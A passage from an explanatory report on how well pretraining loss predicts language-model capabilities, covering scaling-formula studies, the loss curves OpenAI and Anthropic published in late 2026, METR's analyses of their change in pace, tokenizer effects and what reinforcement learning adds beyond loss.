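The formula also shows how an ability can seem to appear suddenly without any threshold. Suppose a benchmark has an $\alpha$ of 0.2 and a model reaches 30% with some reference amount of computation. The formula then gives these scores:

| Computation relative to the reference | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 0.8% |
| 1/100 | 4.9% |
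| 1/10 | 15% |
| 1 | 30% |
| 10 | 47% |
| 100 | 62% |

On a small test, the first score would be hard to tell from zero, so a researcher might conclude that the ability emerged between the first row and the third. Such a curve could produce some of the thresholds Du and colleagues saw, particularly on GSM8K.

Krajewski and colleagues' formula can't predict when a model will first rise above chance. They fitted it only to runs that scored at least five percentage points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. To fit it, a developer therefore needs models that already have some of the ability. When the researchers trained on C4 alone, eight general benchmarks still followed the formula, but scores on mathematics and code stayed at chance. They did not test mixture-of-experts models, in which Nakamura and colleagues found that reasoning can get worse as the loss improves.

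*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar question for models from many developers. It uses about 7,000 models' scores on six benchmarks to estimate the score that 98% of models with a given amount of pretraining computation stay below. This boundary estimates what good later training can achieve, not how a typical model will score. On four benchmarks, a boundary fitted to earlier models also worked for later ones, with the share of new models below it within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On difficult mathematics problems, newer models exceeded the old boundary too often because developers were getting better results from the same computation.

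Before later training, the scores were less orderly, and models with more pretraining computation quite often did worse than models with less. So the amount of computation, though it doesn't fully describe a model's data and training methods, sets fairly stable limits on what a model can achieve after later training. It is much less useful for predicting how a particular pretrained model will score.

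### How often the predictions fail

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) were more pessimistic in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They reexamined 46 benchmarks from an earlier study and checked whether plotting accuracy against a simple transformation of the held-out loss gave a straight line. It did for only 18 (39%). On the others, scores either got worse as the loss fell, went up and down, varied too much to show a clear pattern, showed no trend or rose abruptly.

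The 61% figure depends on one type of curve, so it does not show that those abilities are unpredictable. The abrupt rises followed an S-shape that a more flexible formula might fit. The formula of Krajewski and colleagues can produce such a shape, but they left out low scores and used only twelve popular benchmarks. The two groups therefore asked different questions. Krajewski and colleagues found that a suitable curve can predict accuracy on well-chosen tests once a model is above chance, while the other group found that a simple line often fails on a broad collection of tests.

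Details of the test also mattered. CommonsenseQA scores fluctuated in one set of models but improved smoothly in another, whose developers had used a different number of answer options. On BoolQ, a benchmark of yes/no questions, one set of models showed no trend because their losses were too similar, but the trend appeared over a wider range of losses.

The choice of held-out text had an even larger effect. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, another large corpus. At the same loss on C4, the RedPajama models did better on CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation. The C4 models did better when the same models and CoQA scores were compared at equal loss on computer programs. A model trained on more code has a lower loss on programs, so at any given loss on programs it may have made less progress in ordinary English.

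### What has to stay the same

*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses loss to compare models. It assumes that models with the same loss have the same capabilities as long as their pretraining data is the same. This assumption is based on earlier work that found the pattern across model sizes, training settings, architectures and even tokenizers. Lourie, Cho and colleagues also checked it on models that differed in where they place their normalization layers. On several easy tests, including the easier of the two ARC sets of science questions, accuracy followed a single curve whichever design the models used. The paper states that changing the data breaks the correspondence.

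Poor tuning may explain some of the irregular results in other studies. Settings such as the learning rate strongly affect the loss of small models. When Lourie, Cho and colleagues tried 4 combinations of settings at each model size, the loss showed no regular relationship with scale. With 64 combinations the relationship was clear, and with 256 they could predict the loss of larger models accurately.

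Even when the training data is fixed, loss does not always predict benchmark performance. Nakamura and colleagues used the same corpus for all their main experiments, and models with the same loss still differed in mathematical reasoning. The choice of tests most likely explains why Lourie, Cho and colleagues found a closer relationship. Their largest models had 268 million parameters, and models that small can score above chance only on easy benchmarks. On the easier tests in Nakamura and colleagues' study, TriviaQA and HellaSwag, loss also predicted performance well. Loss seems to be a good predictor for knowledge and everyday language, and a weaker one for problems that take several steps.

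Even where loss predicts benchmark performance, it gives only a rough estimate of when an ability will appear. Suppose the loss in a run follows $1.7 + (D_0/D)^{0.3}$, where $D$ is the number of training tokens and $D_0$ is a constant. Lowering the loss from 2.20 to 2.19 nats takes about 7% more tokens, and lowering it from 1.80 to 1.79 takes about 42% more. If an ability appears at a loss of 1.80 in one run and 1.79 in the next, the second model needs that much more training to acquire it. The flatter the curve, the less precisely a loss threshold predicts when an ability will appear. This is compatible with the results of Du and colleagues, whose curves cover a wide range of losses, and with the weak and inconsistent loss correlations late in OLMoE's run.

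Comparing models with different tokenizers also requires measuring loss per character instead of per token. Suppose one model splits a 1,000-character passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 2.0 nats, or 500 nats in total, and another splits it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 2.4 nats, or 480 in total. The second model has the higher loss per token but predicts the passage better. Loss per character does not correct for differences in training data, so the choice of held-out text remains the main difficulty in comparing models from different developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

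## What the loss curves of OpenAI and Anthropic show

AI companies rarely publish the pretraining losses of their leading models. OpenAI did so on November 22, 2026, when Pachocki proposed loss as a shared measure of progress, and Anthropic followed on December 4 with Kaplan's reply. The immediate reason was that both companies are discussing limits on AI development that would depend partly on loss. The figures also extend the research on loss and benchmark scores to much more capable models. Because they give only one value for each finished model, they can help show whether loss is a good way to compare models, but they cannot show when an ability appears during a run.

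### OpenAI's losses on its own code

Pachocki argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus, and that other techniques mostly harness it. Predicting text is equivalent to compressing it, because an ideal compression scheme needs $-\log_2 p$ bits to store a token that the model gave probability $p$. A million tokens take up about 179 kilobytes at a loss of 0.99 nats and about 137 kilobytes at 0.76 nats.

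OpenAI has tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). For models from GPT-3.5 on, the test text is internal code that the company keeps out of training. The notes *GPT 4.5* quote OpenAI staff calling this codebase "a very good held out" because they know it is not public. Memorizing the test text is therefore unlikely to explain a falling loss. Code is also more predictable than most prose, which helps explain why these losses are well below the roughly 2 nats common on web text.

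overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 nats and GPT-4 about 0.91. The typical (geometric mean) probability given to the right token thus rose from 37% to 40%. A model with a loss of about 0.76, or a typical probability of 47%, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, or a perplexity of about 2.

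These values resemble the loss thresholds that Du and colleagues found for exam questions and school mathematics, but the evidence for them is weaker. Their models shared a corpus, whereas OpenAI's differ in both training data and post-training. Nobody knows whether a model with a loss of 0.76 would have solved the same problems after the simpler post-training that GPT-4 received. Researchers also matched the abilities to the losses only afterward. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

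### The change of pace in 2026

In an analysis for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham plotted OpenAI's loss figures against release date and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. Loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.904, the loss of GPT-4o, to 0.76 would take six and a half years at the earlier rate and eleven months at the later one.

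The earlier rate is an average over an uneven decline. The loss fell by about 0.08 nats between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone, roughly as much as a steady decline of 0.022 a year would produce from 2022 to early 2026. Mowshowitz notes that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model with a loss of about 0.876. How much faster the loss fell in 2026 therefore depends on how one draws the line through the earlier models. METR now gives a range of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

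gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, offers a mundane explanation for the break. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. The company is also widely thought to have failed to scale up its pretraining during those years. Once it had solved the problem, it could apply the accumulated improvements and its unused computing capacity in quick succession. gw does not claim that this is certainly right, but considers it the null hypothesis and thinks METR should have included it.

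If gw is right, the rate of 0.156 a year partly reflects catching up and may not last. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 averages about 0.04 nats a year over the roughly three and a half years from GPT-4 to the autumn of 2026, which is still almost twice METR's earlier rate. Pachocki, however, thinks a similarly large number of pretraining advances could come as soon as 2027.

The way OpenAI measures loss could also explain part of the pattern. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for the new tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a loss of 0.904 per new token would be equivalent to 0.859 per old token, and GPT-4o would have improved on GPT-4 by about 0.05 nats instead of 0.006. An uncorrected tokenizer change could make the flat stretch look flatter than it was, but it would not produce the fall in 2026 unless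 OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact, because recent models train more heavily on code and OpenAI tests them on code. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* provides some evidence against this, because perplexities on code, web text and a mixture of other text correlated strongly across 19 models with downloadable weights. But these were other developers' models, and OpenAI has not published a matching curve for prose. OpenAI also acknowledges that its held-out dataset is small, which matters more for a difference of 0.002 nats than for one of 0.15.

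### What reinforcement learning adds

In reinforcement learning, a pretrained model writes answers to problems, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss before this stage, so what a model learns during it can't change the model's place on the curve. Kaplan considers loss useful for predicting a model's strength after pretraining, but he objects that large-scale reinforcement learning has greatly increased what models can do while the loss has hardly changed.

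His examples use Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index uses item response theory, a statistical method that places models and benchmarks on one scale of ability and difficulty, even if no model has taken every test. The table shows the values from Kaplan's article, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

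| Model | Pretraining loss (nats) | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same as the other two Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same as the other two Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same as the other two Sonnets | 140 |

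GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, as one would expect if OpenAI built both on the same pretrained model, yet their scores differ by 15.5 points. GPT-4.5 predicts OpenAI's code better than o3 does but scores 12 points lower. OpenAI trained o1 and o3, which are reasoning models, with reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before they answer.

Loss does correctly rank the two models without this training. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 nats lower than GPT-4o's, and GPT-4.5 scores 10 points higher. If that ratio held, GPT-4o would have needed a loss of about 0.84 to match o3 through better pretraining alone. o3's loss is only 0.002 nats lower than GPT-4o's. One pair of models is weak evidence for this estimate, but it suggests that most of o3's advantage did not come from better prediction.

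The three Sonnet models are harder to interpret, because their similar losses do not prove that they share a pretrained model. If Anthropic pretrained any of them separately, part of the difference could come from pretraining, as it did among Nakamura and colleagues' models with equal losses.

Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, helps on benchmarks but does not lower the pretraining loss, because the loss is calculated with the model predicting each token without writing anything first. Suppose a program contains the line "assert f(12) ==", and finding the value that follows takes ten steps. A pretrained model might give the right value a probability of 0.2 when predicting it immediately. After reinforcement learning, the model could write out the ten steps and get the value right 90% of the time, while its pretraining loss on the line stays at 1.6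 nats. Pachocki also acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce perplexity.

These gains come after the pretraining loss has stopped falling, but they are not delayed generalization, because reinforcement learning gives a model new problems and a new objective. In the original grokking experiment, the network generalized while still training on the same equations with the same objective. The gap between GPT-4o and o1 would exist even if every ability that GPT-4o gained in pretraining had appeared at the same time as the matching fall in loss.

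The points on the flat part of OpenAI's curve belong to separate models, so they don't form the kind of plateau that Li and colleagues studied in OLMoE. A company that repeatedly built new products on similar pretrained models would produce a flat curve regardless of what happened during each pretraining run.

### Loss and capability sped up at different times

The capability index began to rise faster well before the trend in OpenAI's loss changed. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research group Epoch AI, dates this speedup to April 2024, when growth in the best score on the group's public index accelerated by 90%. Epoch AI notes that this roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat at the time, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed the speedup.

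In 2026 the mismatch reversed. OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, but neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's capability index shows a break at that time. On December 5, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR proposed an explanation, which Techkoll summarizes. They think benchmark scores depend both on how well the underlying model predicts text and on how effectively it uses a long output, and that the balance between the two has varied over time in OpenAI's models.

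Suppose an index rose by 15 points in 2025, with 3 points from better prediction and 12 from better use of long outputs. If those contributions became 10 and 5 in 2026, the index would still rise by 15 points a year despite the faster fall in loss. The weakness of this explanation is that one contribution has to shrink by about as much as the other grows. METR presents the explanation as a hypothesis in a research note, which it reviews less thoroughly than its reports. A few months of data may also be too little to reveal a break in an index that combines many imperfect tests.

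Ivanov estimated how much capability rises when loss does not change. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted their scores on Epoch AI's index to a linear formula:

$$\text{score} = a + b \cdot \text{loss} + c \cdot \text{release date}$$

The loss is measured on the pretrained model and adjusted for differences between tokenizers, while the release date is the finished model's. The fitted value of $c$ was 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. A model released 18 months after another with the same loss would therefore score about 10 points higher. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year during the reasoning era, so progress at a fixed loss was about 52% as fast as overall progress.

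The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, which suggests that loss is a useful measure of capability among models of a similar age. But the release date reflects everything that improved over time at a given loss, including reinforcement learning and pretraining changes that help on benchmarks but not with prediction. Newer models also tend to have lower losses, so it is hard to separate the effects of loss and release date with only 19 models. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. The examples from Anthropic can't settle this, because its index includes many internal benchmarks and, according to the *Epoch AI* notes, its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's public ones.

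### Why the two companies' losses are not comparable

Anthropic also measures loss on its own code. A company whose code contains many standard phrases will report a lower loss than one whose code is unusual, even if their models are equally good. Lourie, Hu and Cho found that the choice of held-out text can change which models seem better at equal loss.

Developers can also change a model's loss without changing what it can do. oaoage lists this among Kaplan's objections, along with the concern that a limit on loss would push companies toward reinforcement learning. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains the letter, however capable it is otherwise.

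Kaplan therefore considers only the slopes of the two curves comparable, and even those must be compared carefully. Suppose two companies test the same model on equally difficult code, but half of the second company's tokens are boilerplate that every model predicts almost perfectly. An improvement that lowers the first company's loss from 0.90 to 0.80 would lower the second's from 0.45 to 0.40, so the second curve would fall half as fast. The ratio of the later rate of decline to the earlier one would be the same for both companies, which makes it a better basis for comparison than the slope in nats.

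METR made this kind of comparison after Anthropic published its curve. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also appears to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks part of the difference may come from earlier years, when OpenAI's loss was relatively flat and Anthropic's kept falling. That fits gw's view that OpenAI was catching up after a delay of its own. But if Anthropic's loss also began falling faster, a delay at OpenAI cannot be the whole explanation.
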